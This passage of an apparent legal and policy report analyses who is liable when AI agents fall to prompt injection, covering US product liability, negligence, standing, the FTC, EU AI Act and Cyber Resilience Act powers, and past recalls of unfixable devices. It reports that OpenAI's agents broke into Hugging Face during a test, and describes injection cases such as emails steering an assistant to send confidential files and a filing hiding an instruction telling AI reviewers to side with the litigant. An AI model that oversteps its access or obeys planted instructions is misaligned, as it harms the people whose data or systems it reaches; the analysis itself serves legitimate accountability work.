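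The rule covers alternative designs that would only have reduced the risk. A plaintiff can therefore propose one even though manufacturers will argue that they had no alternative because no known defense stops the attack class. If a mail server that holds messages to new recipients for approval would have kept a client's file from leaving the office, the client can propose that server as the alternative, even though the model would still have followed the attacker's instructions. The warehouse worker whose foot was crushed can likewise propose a separate speed controller.

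The parties will then argue about whether a less capable assistant is an alternative design or a different product. A comment in the Restatement helps manufacturers because it warns against excessive safety, giving the example of cars that cannot go faster than 20 miles per hour. A New Jersey statute contains a similar idea. Under New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Exemptions from liability* (2020), a manufacturer is not liable for a design if no practical and technically feasible alternative would have prevented the harm "without substantially impairing" the product's intended function. New Jersey Courts' *Design Defect* (1999), a set of model jury instructions with notes for judges, explains that this legal defense "ends the case" if the manufacturer proves it.

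Requiring approval for new recipients probably wouldn't substantially impair an office assistant, because it could still read, summarize, draft and answer known contacts. A ban on all sending would be harder to present as an alternative if the manufacturer sells the product as an agent that answers mail unsupervised. For designs that restrict where data may flow, the parties could cite measurements. In the tests described earlier, the agent failed about a quarter of the tasks it had previously completed under one such policy, and more than half under the other. Jurors could reasonably agree that the second loss is substantial but disagree about the first.

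Under the New Jersey instructions, several designs can also be reasonably safe, so the manufacturer does not lose merely because another one was better. The claimant's alternative must make the product safer overall, and showing that it would have prevented this particular accident is not enough. If the worker proposed cutting the robot's power whenever it detects an unfamiliar voice, the manufacturer could answer that a robot without power may drop its load on somebody else.

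### Claims without an alternative

The Restatement makes an exception for designs that are "manifestly unreasonable" because they are very dangerous and have little social value. Its example is an exploding cigar that sets a man's beard on fire. A jury could find the cigar defective even if no safer version would work as a prank.

James Parish relied on this exception after he tried a back somersault on his brother's trampoline, landed on his head and became quadriplegic. He conceded that he had no safer design to propose but argued that nobody could use a backyard trampoline safely. The Supreme Court of Iowa rejected the claim without a trial. The court noted that about 14 million people used trampolines, which provided exercise and had some medical uses, and that by Parish's own figures only 2.1 percent of trampolines were linked to injuries in 2002. It also cited the Restatement's view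 that legislatures and agencies are usually better placed than courts to decide whether a common but dangerous product should be sold.

An office assistant would almost certainly fall outside the exception too, since many people find it useful. The claimant would also have trouble proving a high degree of danger, because nobody has injury figures for prompt injection like those for trampolines. While the Restatement was still a draft, Toke (1996) argued in *Categorical Liability for Manifestly Unreasonable Designs* for removing even this narrow exception.

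The Supreme Court of New Jersey was much more generous to claimants in *O'Brien v. Muskin Corp* (1983). In 1974, Gary O'Brien dived into an above-ground pool about three and a half feet deep. His hands slid apart on the vinyl bottom and he struck his head. His expert knew of no above-ground pool without a vinyl lining, and the trial judge did not let the jury consider the design. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial, holding that the jury should have considered the design because a pool's risks could outweigh its usefulness even if nobody knew another way to make the bottom.

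The court listed factors for weighing a product's risks against its usefulness, including how likely and how serious an injury is, whether a substitute exists, and whether users can avoid the danger. It also distinguished essential products from luxuries. Under this approach, evidence that a product meets the state of the art helps the manufacturer but does not decide the case. A client whose records leaked could argue, without designing a better assistant, that automatic sending is a convenience whose risk is too high.

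New Jersey's legislature soon closed most of this route. By the mid-1980s, according to a history from New Jersey Courts, large awards had created a sense that manufacturers carried an unfair burden, and in 1987 the legislature passed the statute with the "ends the case" rule. A court may now disregard the lack of an alternative only if clear and convincing evidence shows that the product is egregiously unsafe, that it has little or no usefulness, and that either ordinary users cannot know its risks or it threatens serious injury to other people. A bystander hurt by a robot could show that it threatens other people but would probably fail to show that it has little or no usefulness.

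The O'Brien approach is better suited to a flaw that nobody can remove, because it makes the manufacturer justify selling the product at all. The alternative-design rule can shield an industry from liability because it has no safer option. But under O'Brien, different juries could reach opposite conclusions about the same assistant, and a manufacturer cannot redesign its product for each of them. That problem is smaller when the claimant identifies a specific function that the manufacturer should have restricted, as most victims of prompt injection could.

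Some states offer another way around the alternative-design rule: the consumer-expectations test, under which a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer expects. Clune (2024), in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations*, writes that about half the states have dropped or restricted this test. New Jersey's jury instructions reserve it for obvious defects, such as bicycle brakes that do not hold. A customer could plausibly argue that nobody expects an assistant to send confidential files to a stranger who asks for them. The manufacturer would answer that ordinary consumers have no settled expectations about how a language model handles hostile text, and some judges would accept that.

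### Are language models "unavoidably unsafe"?

An older rule seems to fit manufacturers in this position. Comment k to section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965) covers products that nobody can make safe with present knowledge but whose benefits justify their risks. The classic example is the early rabies vaccine, which could cause serious harm, although untreated rabies was nearly always fatal. The seller of such a product is not strictly liable if it prepares the product properly and gives a proper warning.

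Courts have applied comment k mainly to medicines, for reasons that mostly do not carry over to software. Ausness explains that drugs, vaccines and medical devices receive special treatment because of their high social value. An assistant that saves an employee half an hour a day has some value, but a court is unlikely to rate it as highly as a rabies vaccine. A drug company also often cannot remove a side effect without making a different drug, whereas the maker of an assistant can limit the harm from an attack without changing the model, for example by disconnecting it from outgoing mail.

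The drug cases also involve doctors and regulators, who have no equivalent for an AI office assistant. A doctor normally receives the warning and decides whether the medicine suits the patient. A federal agency has approved the drug and its label, and that approval decided *Bartlett* in the manufacturer's favor. The client whose file leaks has no adviser comparable to the doctor and may not even know that the law firm uses an AI assistant.

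Software manufacturers may have a stronger defense under the New Jersey statute, which is not limited to medicines. It excludes liability for harm from an "unavoidably unsafe aspect" of a product if the product carried an adequate warning. The model's tendency to confuse data with instructions may well be unavoidable today. But the claimant can argue that the unsafe aspect was the combination of that model with access to private files and the ability to send email, which the manufacturer could have avoided.

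The manufacturer of the medical device that checks patients' records for dangerous drug combinations would have a better claim to comment k's protection. It would still have to show that it had limited what a planted instruction could do.

### Warnings that users can act on

A claimant who cannot prove that a better design was possible may still be able to prove that the manufacturer should have given a better warning. Under section 2(c) of the Third Restatement, a product is defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced the foreseeable risk and their omission makes the product not reasonably safe.

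Parish also lost this part of his case. The trampoline had warnings on its mat, on each leg, on a placard and in the manual, and several told users not to do somersaults, which is what he had done. An employee who uses an AI office assistant has no comparable way to follow a warning. She usually cannot tell which email contains a hidden instruction, and she cannot stop the assistant from reading her mail without giving up its main function. The warning will be more useful to the company's IT department than to her, provided it explains which action an attacker could trigger and how to switch that action off.

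Manufacturers sometimes argue that they need not warn about obvious dangers. Ausness describes such a rule for hazards the average consumer should know about. Security specialists know about prompt injection, but the average office worker may know only that AI makes mistakes, which is a different danger. The argument will therefore be stronger against a bank with a security team than against a small shop.

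Even a good warning also doesn't protect clients or bystanders, who never read it. In *O'Brien*, one judge would have held that an adequate warning cures a dangerous design if no alternative is known. The majority objected that manufacturers could then protect themselves just by adding warnings, however many people their products killed or maimed. That objection is especially strong for AI agents, because most of the people they can harm are not their users.

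#### New dangers after the sale

If a new attack appears after the sale, section 10 of the Third Restatement may require a further warning. The manufacturer must give one when a reasonable seller would, which depends on four conditions:

- It knows or should know that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
- It can identify the people to warn and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk.
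- It can communicate the warning effectively, and those people can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning.

The maker of an online assistant could rarely argue that warning users was too burdensome, because it can put a notice on every user's screen the same day, whereas lawn mower makers often struggle to find their customers. It might argue that users already knew about prompt injection, but users can be aware of the general problem without knowing that an attacker can now take files through calendar invitations.

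Not every state accepts the duty. Bexis, a blogger who writes from the manufacturers' side, cites Illinois as rejecting both a duty to warn and a duty to recall after sale, while Kansas requires reasonable efforts to warn but leaves recalls to agencies and the legislature. A manufacturer that sells nationally should follow the stricter states' rules, since it gains almost nothing by withholding an on-screen notice from customers in Illinois.

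#### No recall without an order

Courts are much more reluctant to impose a duty to recall. Under section 11 of the Restatement, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government directive specifically required the recall or the seller began one voluntarily. Even then, the seller is liable only if it did not act reasonably in carrying out the recall. Bexis lists decisions from dozens of states rejecting a broader duty, for products including lift trucks, medicines and toasters.

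The courts reason that agencies can gather better data about the effects of a recall, and that manufacturers might hesitate to improve a product if each improvement obliged them to take back the older ones. A Georgia court added that finding and replacing mass-market products can be enormously expensive.

The expense argument is weak for an assistant that runs on the manufacturer's servers, because the manufacturer can switch off automatic sending for every customer at once. The other reasons still have some force. A judge who hears one victim's case may know little about the thousands of offices that depend on the function. However, section 11 protects a manufacturer only from a duty to take back what it has already sold. The manufacturer can still be liable for injuries caused by a defective design, including those from copies it sells after learning of the danger.

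The date of sale is hard to determine for online software. If a customer pays monthly and the manufacturer changes the model every few weeks, a court could treat the original subscription as the only sale, or it could treat each renewal or major update as a new supply and judge the design by what was known on that date. The second approach fits the product better, because the manufacturer chooses each month what to supply.

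### Negligence and the attacker's crime

A claimant can also argue that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer will probably blame the criminal who sent the email. Under American law, a third party's crime can break the chain of causation, but usually not if the risk of that crime was what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a company that sells a worthless lock cannot escape liability merely because a burglar opened it.

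OpenAI is using foreseeability to defend itself against lawsuits claiming that ChatGPT encouraged or helped the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* (Curley, 2026). Whatever the court decides, this argument will help less with prompt injection, because a manufacturer knows that someone will probably send a malicious email, even if it cannot know who.

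The manufacturer may also argue that its competitors sell equally vulnerable products. The federal appeals court in New York rejected a similar argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs had lost their barges in a storm off the Atlantic coast after their crews, who had no working radio receivers, missed the weather warnings. Tug owners did not generally supply such radios, but the court held these owners liable because, as Judge Learned Hand reasoned, a whole industry may be too slow to adopt new and available devices.

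*The T.J. Hooper* supports a claim that a manufacturer should have used approval for new recipients or an independent speed limit, even if nobody else did, but not a claim that it should have invented a complete defense, because Hand stressed that suitable radios were available, cheap and reasonably reliable. A claim that it should have used CaMeL, the design that separates instructions from data, falls between the two, because CaMeL is available but manufacturers can fairly point to the tasks it cannot complete.

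A business that can prove negligence may still not recover the money it lost. Most states restrict tort claims for purely economic loss, so a company that loses a contract after a leak may be able to sue the manufacturer only under contract law, as in the EU.

#### What the Federal Trade Commission calls reasonable

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, can act without waiting for an injured person to sue. It may treat a practice as unfair if the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The agency has used this power against companies with poor data security. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), which followed three breaches of a hotel group's computer systems, a federal appeals court confirmed that the power extends to cybersecurity.

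The test suits prompt injection fairly well, since the client whose file leaks could not have avoided the injury. But the FTC must also specify what the company should do. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), another appeals court threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to maintain a reasonable security program, because the order was too vague to enforce. An order to "make the assistant reasonably secure against prompt injection" might fail for the same reason. The FTC could much more easily enforce an order to require approval before the assistant sends a file to a new address.

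### Why claims fail before anyone is hurt

Customers might want compensation as soon as they learn that a product is vulnerable. A federal court can hear their case only if they have "standing", which requires a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent. Owners of hackable cars found such an injury hard to prove.

In *Cahen v. Toyota*, car owners sued Toyota, Ford and General Motors, alleging that hackers could reach the computers that control steering and braking. They also claimed they had paid too much for insecure cars. Nobody had hacked their cars, and the owners knew of no hacking outside controlled tests. A federal court in California dismissed the case in 2015, and an appeals court agreed in 2017. The courts found that the risk of a future attack was too speculative and that the owners had not given adequate facts to show their cars were worth less.

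*Flynn v. FCA* followed a 2015 demonstration in which two researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet while a journalist was driving it on a highway. Jeep owners sued the manufacturer, claiming that they would have paid less if they had known about the flaw. When the manufacturer challenged the factual basis for their standing to sue, the owners relied on their complaint and offered no evidence that they had overpaid. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 2022.

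People who had bought computers with Intel processors sued Intel over the hardware flaws Spectre and Meltdown. They said Intel had sold them defective chips without disclosing the problem and that the patches slowed their machines. A court dismissed the case because they had not adequately alleged that Intel's conduct was deceptive or unfair, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2023.

Buyers of an office assistant would face both problems. They would need evidence that the product was worth less, such as the price difference between products with and without strong protections. They would also struggle to argue that the manufacturer hid a flaw it had described on its website. Their case would be stronger if an advertisement had promised that the product "stops" prompt injection. A recent suit over Google's Gemini assistant is similar, though it concerned privacy. Law360's *Google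 Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed the users' claims because they gave too few details about the data Google had accessed or the harm the users might suffer. The judge allowed the users to try again.

Courts can reasonably refuse damages to millions of people who have lost nothing. But if courts act only after an injury, liability law cannot keep a dangerous function off the market before it harms someone. Regulators and state attorneys general have to do that.

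### Is AI software a product?

Strict product liability usually does not cover services, so the maker of an AI assistant may argue that it sells a service. The leading decision against that argument is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia alleged that a chatbot app had contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss her claims, arguing in part that software is not a product. According to McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), the court treated the app as a product insofar as her claims arose from defects in it rather than from "ideas or expressions" within it. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) notes that the court refused in July 2025 to let the defendants appeal the ruling early.

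*Garcia* is one trial court's decision at an early stage, and other courts need not follow it. Companies continue to dispute the point:

- In consolidated California cases, OpenAI described ChatGPT as a "software based service". The National Law Review considers the question unsettled and potentially decisive.
- In the Florida State University cases, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT cannot be a product, as Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, reports. In late November it asked the court to dismiss the amended claims too, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*.
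- Mealey's' *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) reports Google's argument that a chatbot's changing outputs are unsuitable for product liability.

Liability for AI also raises free-speech concerns. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, an article by the free-speech organization FIRE, recalls two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia and eating poisonous mushrooms. A federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher liable, because authors might otherwise be afraid to write about anything risky. FIRE worries that broad liability would make chatbots withhold useful information, but it accepts that agents that act in the world may need different treatment.

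That distinction helps victims of prompt injection. A client whose file went to a stranger is complaining about what the assistant did and the permissions that allowed it, not about an idea it expressed. Under *Garcia*, this looks like a claim about the app's design. A false summary that hides an urgent medical referral is harder to classify because the harm comes through words. The warehouse robot raises little difficulty because a machine is clearly a product.

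### Lawsuits and bills in late 2026

No American court appears to have ruled on a claim for damages caused by prompt injection. However, Tom's Hardware's *Plaintiff busted trying to use AI prompt injection to win court case* describes a litigant who used the technique in a filing, where he hid an instruction telling any AI model that reviewed the text to side with him.

The closest cases concern OpenAI's own agents, which broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test. These cases may decide how far a manufacturer is liable for what its agents do, but not who pays when an attacker's email tricks an agent, because no outsider had tricked OpenAI's agents. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer-access and unfair competition laws. Its position is that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its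 agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that the group suing OpenAI does not claim to be a victim and wants an injunction. Its founder decided to act after Hugging Face indicated that it would not. OpenAI says the lawsuit has no merit. The group's right to sue may be the weakest point in its case. State courts are not bound by the federal rules on standing, but California's unfair competition law generally requires private claimants to have lost money or property.

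California's attorney general, who does not have that problem, sued OpenAI in November for public nuisance and unfair competition. He asked the court to order the company to change its practices and surrender profits. He counts 80 known incidents, though NetNewsLedger's *California sues OpenAI over safeguards after AI agent hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that these are not 80 confirmed attacks on outside organizations. OpenAI replies that it has strengthened its safeguards and that the case singles it out for a problem other laboratories share.

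Florida's attorney general wants a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party, and to require it to warn that ChatGPT is unsafe, according to *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (National Law Review, 2026). Eight other state attorneys general sued in their own courts on 14 October. They allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while its design exposed children and other vulnerable users to serious risks, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). If such suits succeed, a state could restrict a product before anyone proves a personal injury, and a manufacturer could face different orders in different states.

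Legislators could settle some of these questions. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties later sought to make manufacturers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable for misuse. Since January 2026, California law has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, though they can still argue that they took reasonable care or that the claimant has not proved causation.

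Even if the law treated AI as a product, the victim of a flaw that nobody can remove might still have to prove that a better design was possible. A legislature could remove that obstacle by making manufacturers strictly liable for certain harms. Open Casebook's *Strict Liability and Product Liability*, a law school text, argues for strict liability while a technology is new and nobody knows what safety standard to require, with a possible return to negligence later. This argument fits agents that can send files or move machinery, because the manufacturer chose to add the dangerous function. It is less convincing for tools that only draft text for a person to check.

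## When have regulators withdrawn products that could not be fixed?

Liability law mostly applies only after somebody has been harmed, but regulators can act earlier. They have broad powers to withdraw products but have seldom used them against security flaws. Of four well-known products with flaws that had no complete fix when the flaws became public, the manufacturer recalled one, authorities told some users to stop using another, and two stayed in use.

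### Powers under the AI Act

The manufacturer has to act first. Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a manufacturer with reason to think that its high-risk system violates the AI Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, this duty starts with the other duties for high-risk systems, in December 2027 at the earliest. Disabling suits software well. A manufacturer that runs a CV screener on its own servers, for example, can switch it off for every customer at once.

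This duty depends on a violation of the Act, so a flaw alone does not trigger it. Article 20 also requires a manufacturer that learns its system presents a risk to investigate the causes and inform the authorities, in particular about "the nature of the non-compliance". The better reading is that this second duty applies even when a system is vulnerable to prompt injection but meets every requirement, because the duty starts when the manufacturer learns of the risk, and the authorities need the information to use their powers over compliant systems. A manufacturer might argue, however, that if its system meets every requirement, it has no non-compliance to report.

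National market surveillance authorities, which police products on sale, can act without waiting for the manufacturer. *Article 79* of the EU's AI Act requires them to evaluate an AI system if they have sufficient reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act takes its definition of "risk" from the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation, under which the possible harm must go beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's intended purpose.

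If the system violates the Act, the authority must order the manufacturer to bring it into compliance, withdraw it or recall it within at most 15 working days. A manufacturer can often patch an ordinary fault in that time, but if the violation is a weakness to prompt injection, the manufacturer can only restrict the system or stop supplying it.

If the manufacturer does not act, the authority can restrict, withdraw or recall the system. The measure counts as justified if neither the Commission nor another member state's authority objects within three months. Authorities in the other member states must then take appropriate measures too, so a single national authority can start a withdrawal across the EU.

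This power probably would not cover an ordinary office assistant. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79* lists the grounds an authority may give for finding a violation. Apart from prohibited practices, transparency duties and faulty technical standards, these grounds concern only high-risk systems. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that most AI agents come under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. The power also has little effect on high-risk systems yet. Article 79 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the requirements for high-risk systems such as CV screeners do not apply yet.

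### Systems that comply and are still dangerous

Suppose the manufacturer of the CV screener has done everything the Act requires. It has tested the screener against adaptive attackers, taken every feasible measure and judged the remaining risk acceptable, but a planted instruction still sometimes puts a dishonest candidate at the top of the list. Article 79 does not let the authority order a withdrawal, because the manufacturer has not broken any rule.

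Article 82 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but still present a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or "other aspects of public interest protection". The authority must require the manufacturer to take all appropriate measures so that the system "no longer presents that risk". This order requires a result, whereas the manufacturer's duty before sale is largely one of effort. The authority does not have to prove that the manufacturer overlooked a feasible defense.

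A system can comply and still be too risky, even though Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be acceptable. The manufacturer usually decides whether it is, and even a careful manufacturer can be wrong. Circumstances can also change. An attack that took an expert a week when the screener went on sale may later be available to any candidate as a free program.

Manufacturers should be able to comply with Article 82 even though nobody can reduce the risk of prompt injection to zero, because of the special meaning of "risk". They have to bring the danger back to a reasonable and acceptable level, for instance by having a recruiter read every CV before the screener's ranking takes effect.

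It is less clear whether an authority can order a withdrawal under Article 82, which, unlike Articles 20 and 79, does not mention one. A manufacturer could argue that the legislature left the word out on purpose. But if no change would make the risk acceptable, withdrawal is the only measure that produces the required result. The Commission must review each measure and decide whether it is justified, which gives the manufacturer some protection against an overzealous authority.

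### Powers under the Cyber Resilience Act

Under Article 54 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, an authority can order a manufacturer to correct, withdraw or recall a noncompliant product that presents a significant cybersecurity risk. Article 57 covers compliant products that present such a risk and also endanger people's health or safety, the protection of fundamental rights, the services of essential organizations such as large hospitals, or another public interest. The possible measures expressly include withdrawal and recall, and must be "commensurate with the nature of those risks".

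Article 57 could therefore apply to an installed office assistant that leaks a hospital's files, even though product liability law would usually not compensate anyone for the leak itself. A measure under Article 57 is not a punishment, whereas the CRA's fines, which can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, are for manufacturers that violate its rules.

In exceptional cases, the Commission can order a withdrawal or recall throughout the EU if national authorities have not acted effectively. In an example from a recital, reproduced with Springlex's *Article 57* (2024), attackers are exploiting known vulnerabilities in a widely sold, noncompliant product that key industries use, and the manufacturer "does not provide available patches". This resembles an attack class without a defense, although "available" might mean that a patch exists and the manufacturer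 is withholding it. But the case is only an example, and customers are equally exposed if no patch exists.

The Market Surveillance Regulation, which also applies to products under the CRA, treats withdrawal as a last resort. Under Article 19, as published by EUR-Lex (2024), authorities must ensure the withdrawal or recall of a product that presents a serious risk, or prohibit its sale, if there is "no other effective means available to eliminate the serious risk". To decide whether a risk is serious, they must assess the hazard and how likely it is. The existence of a safer product, or the possibility of making this one safer, is not a reason to call the risk serious. An authority therefore could not withdraw an office assistant merely because a competitor's model resists prompt injection better. It would have to show that the assistant itself presents a serious risk. But Article 19 makes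 no exception for serious risks that nobody knows how to reduce.

### Who decides, and what they can withdraw

The 2026 amendments to the AI Act divided these powers between the Commission's AI Office and national authorities. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office alone supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company. It would therefore supervise a CV screener made by the developer of the underlying language model, while a national authority would supervise an identical screener that a smaller company built on the same model. The two regulators could reach different conclusions about the same weakness. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, lists exceptions that stay with national authorities, including systems used in the administration of justice and by the police. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that the division of authority could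 delay intervention.

For the warehouse robot, authorities will have to rely mainly on machinery law and the CRA, and less on the AI Act. Orrick explains that the amendments moved the Machinery Regulation to a different part of the Act's annex, so fewer of the Act's duties apply to machines.

The European Commission can also act against the underlying model. *Article 93* lets it request that the manufacturer of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission may also request mitigation if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, which is roughly a risk from the most capable models that could affect the whole EU market. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the manufacturer. If the manufacturer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close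 the case.

Article 93 has applied since 2 August 2026, and the Commission can fine a manufacturer that refuses a request under it. It is poorly suited to prompt injection as a whole, because withdrawing one model would disable every product built on it, including harmless ones, and customers would switch to another model with the same weakness. Withdrawal would make more sense if one model were far more vulnerable than the rest or contained a hidden backdoor. However, if the manufacturer has published the model for anyone to download, a recall cannot retrieve the copies.

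### American recall powers

American recall powers depend on the type of product. "Recall" also has a wider meaning in the United States than in this report. It includes repairs and software updates, so a recalled product may never leave the customer's home.

If a medical device would probably cause serious harm or death, section 518(e) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) order the manufacturer to stop distributing it and to tell health professionals to stop using it. After giving the manufacturer a chance to be heard, the FDA can order a recall. The recall order cannot take devices from individual patients. It also cannot take them from hospitals if removing them would be more dangerous than leaving them in use.

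The FDA can separately order a manufacturer to repair a device, replace it or refund its price. Among other conditions, the agency must have reasonable grounds to believe the device was not properly designed or made by the standards of the state of the art at the time. A manufacturer that used every technique then known could therefore defeat such an order. By contrast, Article 82 of the AI Act applies even if the manufacturer has complied fully.

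The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order a carmaker to remedy a safety defect free of charge. The carmaker must repair the car, replace it or refund the price minus depreciation, so if no repair is possible, it still owes the owner a replacement or a refund. Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles after researchers took control of a Jeep in 2015, but a software update was available.

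The Consumer Product Safety Commission has similar powers over household products. Congress also expressly allowed it to ban a product that presents an unreasonable risk of injury if "no feasible consumer product safety standard" would adequately protect the public. However, the agency deals with physical injury, so it could act against a dangerous home robot but not against an office assistant that leaks files. It also has no power over the warehouse robot, which is workplace equipment. The federal workplace safety agency can require an employer to protect its staff from that robot but cannot order the manufacturer to recall it.

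### Four products without a fix

#### Medtronic's insulin pumps

Medtronic's older MiniMed insulin pumps accepted wireless commands from other devices, such as a remote control. According to the FDA's *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (2019), a stranger nearby could connect to a pump and make it deliver too much insulin or none, either of which could be life-threatening. Medtronic could not update the pumps to remove the danger.

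In June 2019, Medtronic recalled the pumps and offered patients replacements with better protection. Healio (2019) reports that the company had identified 4,000 patients in the United States and was tracing others through its distributors. The FDA knew of no patient who had been harmed. It recommended that patients switch pumps and, while they waited, keep the old pump within their control, keep its serial number private and watch their blood sugar closely.

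Medtronic could easily provide replacements. For several models, the FDA listed only older software versions as affected, which suggests that the company was already making pumps without this weakness. The recall still had a drawback for some patients. Sarah Zhang reported in The Atlantic in 2019 that people with diabetes were seeking out old pumps because outside software could control them, and using them to build systems that adjusted insulin automatically.

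#### Medtronic's defibrillators

Three months earlier, the FDA had dealt with a similar flaw in Medtronic's implanted defibrillators, which shock the heart out of a dangerous rhythm. The devices use a radio system called Conexus to exchange data with monitors and the equipment doctors use to adjust them. Conexus did not encrypt the data or check who was sending it. An attacker within a few meters might have been able to read the data or change a device's settings while its radio was active.

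The flaw affected as many as 750,000 devices, nearly 190 times the number of pump patients identified in the United States. Again, the FDA knew of no harm to patients. It advised patients and doctors to keep using the devices and their home monitors while Medtronic developed updates. The company released updates for many affected models from 2020 onward.

These two cases are useful to compare because they share a manufacturer, agency, year and kind of weakness, and neither had known victims. But replacing a defibrillator requires surgery. If even one operation in 100 led to a serious complication, replacing 750,000 devices would harm 7,500 people to prevent an attack that nobody had reported. Turning off the home monitors would also have been risky, since doctors use them to notice problems early. Medtronic also expected to be able to update the defibrillators, which it could not do with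 the pumps.

#### Contec's patient monitors

The Contec CMS8000 is a patient monitor that displays vital signs such as heart rate and blood oxygen. In January 2025, the FDA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that the monitor sent patient data to a fixed internet address built into it. It could also download files from that address and run them unchecked, so an outsider might be able to take control of the monitor and make it display false readings. There was no patch at the time. The FDA knew of no injuries or security incidents, and the agencies did not state in their notices how many monitors were in use.

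The FDA advised hospitals and patients who relied on remote monitoring to unplug their Contec monitors and find an alternative. Everyone else could keep using the monitors at the bedside if they disconnected the network cable and turned off the wireless connection. If they could not turn off the wireless connection, they too should stop using the monitors. This advice to users was not an order to Contec to recall the monitors.

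CISA called the function a backdoor. Researchers at the security company Claroty later argued that it was more likely careless design, since the manual mentioned the address. The answer affects how to judge Contec's conduct but hardly changes the advice, because a monitor that runs unchecked files is dangerous either way.

#### Processors with Spectre flaws

To save time, a modern processor guesses which instructions a program will need next and starts on them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its memory. In January 2018, researchers announced that a malicious program could use these traces to work out secrets such as passwords. They called the flaw Spectre. It affected processors from Intel, AMD and Arm, which were in most of the world's computers and phones, billions of devices in total.

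The CERT Coordination Center, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University partly funded by the US government, first advised replacing the processor, but soon changed its advice to installing updates. The original advice was technically sound because the flaw was in the hardware, but hardly anyone could have followed it. Competing manufacturers' processors had the same weakness, and nobody could have replaced billions of processors in a reasonable time.

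No regulator ordered a withdrawal, and the processors stayed on sale. Companies changed operating systems, browsers and the processors' internal code to make the attack harder, and built some protection into the hardware of later designs. Researchers keep finding new variants. Publicly confirmed attacks on ordinary users are rare, if there have been any. Buyers who sued over the flaws had little success.

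| Product | Devices or patients affected | Harm known at the time | Alternative for users | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMed insulin pumps, 2019 | 4,000 US patients identified | None | Another pump, which Medtronic supplied | Recall and replacement |
| Conexus defibrillators, 2019 | Up to 750,000 devices | None | Surgery | Keep using; updates later |
| Contec monitors, 2025 | Number not announced | None | Another monitor, or bedside use without a network | Disconnect or stop using |
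| Spectre processors, 2018 | Billions of devices | None confirmed | Almost none | Keep using; partial fixes |

### The rule for American federal agencies

The US government has a general rule about flaws without a fix, but it governs the use of products, not their sale. In November 2021, CISA (2021) issued a directive requiring civilian federal agencies to deal with each vulnerability in a public CISA catalog by a deadline. The usual instruction is to apply the manufacturer's mitigations or "discontinue use of the product if mitigations are unavailable". The directive does not bind private companies, though CISA strongly recommends that they prioritize the same flaws.

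Under CISA's *BOD 22-01*, even a serious flaw enters the catalog only if there is reliable evidence that attackers are actively using it. The rule would be unworkable without this condition, because software contains far more serious flaws than anyone has fixed. Simon and colleagues cite an estimated 6,202 high- or critical-severity flaws that one AI model found in open-source software. Maintainers had confirmed fixes for only 97 of them by 22 May 2026. Many of the others can presumably be fixed, but the figures show how much software the government would have to stop using if the lack of a patch were enough.

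At least one flaw in AI software has come under the rule. In May 2025, CISA added a vulnerability in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities. The flaw let outsiders run their own code on a server because Langflow did not check who was sending it. This was an ordinary programming mistake that did not involve tricking a language model, and a newer version of Langflow corrected it.

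Prompt injection as a class could not enter CISA's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities, because each entry needs a CVE number and CVE records do not suit whole classes of attack. CISA also requires a clear action that users can take. It could list a prompt injection flaw in a particular assistant if criminals were exploiting it and agencies could respond by disabling a function. But if a filter that fails against adaptive attackers counted as a mitigation under the rule, an agency could install one and keep using a product that remained easy to attack.

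### What authorities did about AI agents in 2026

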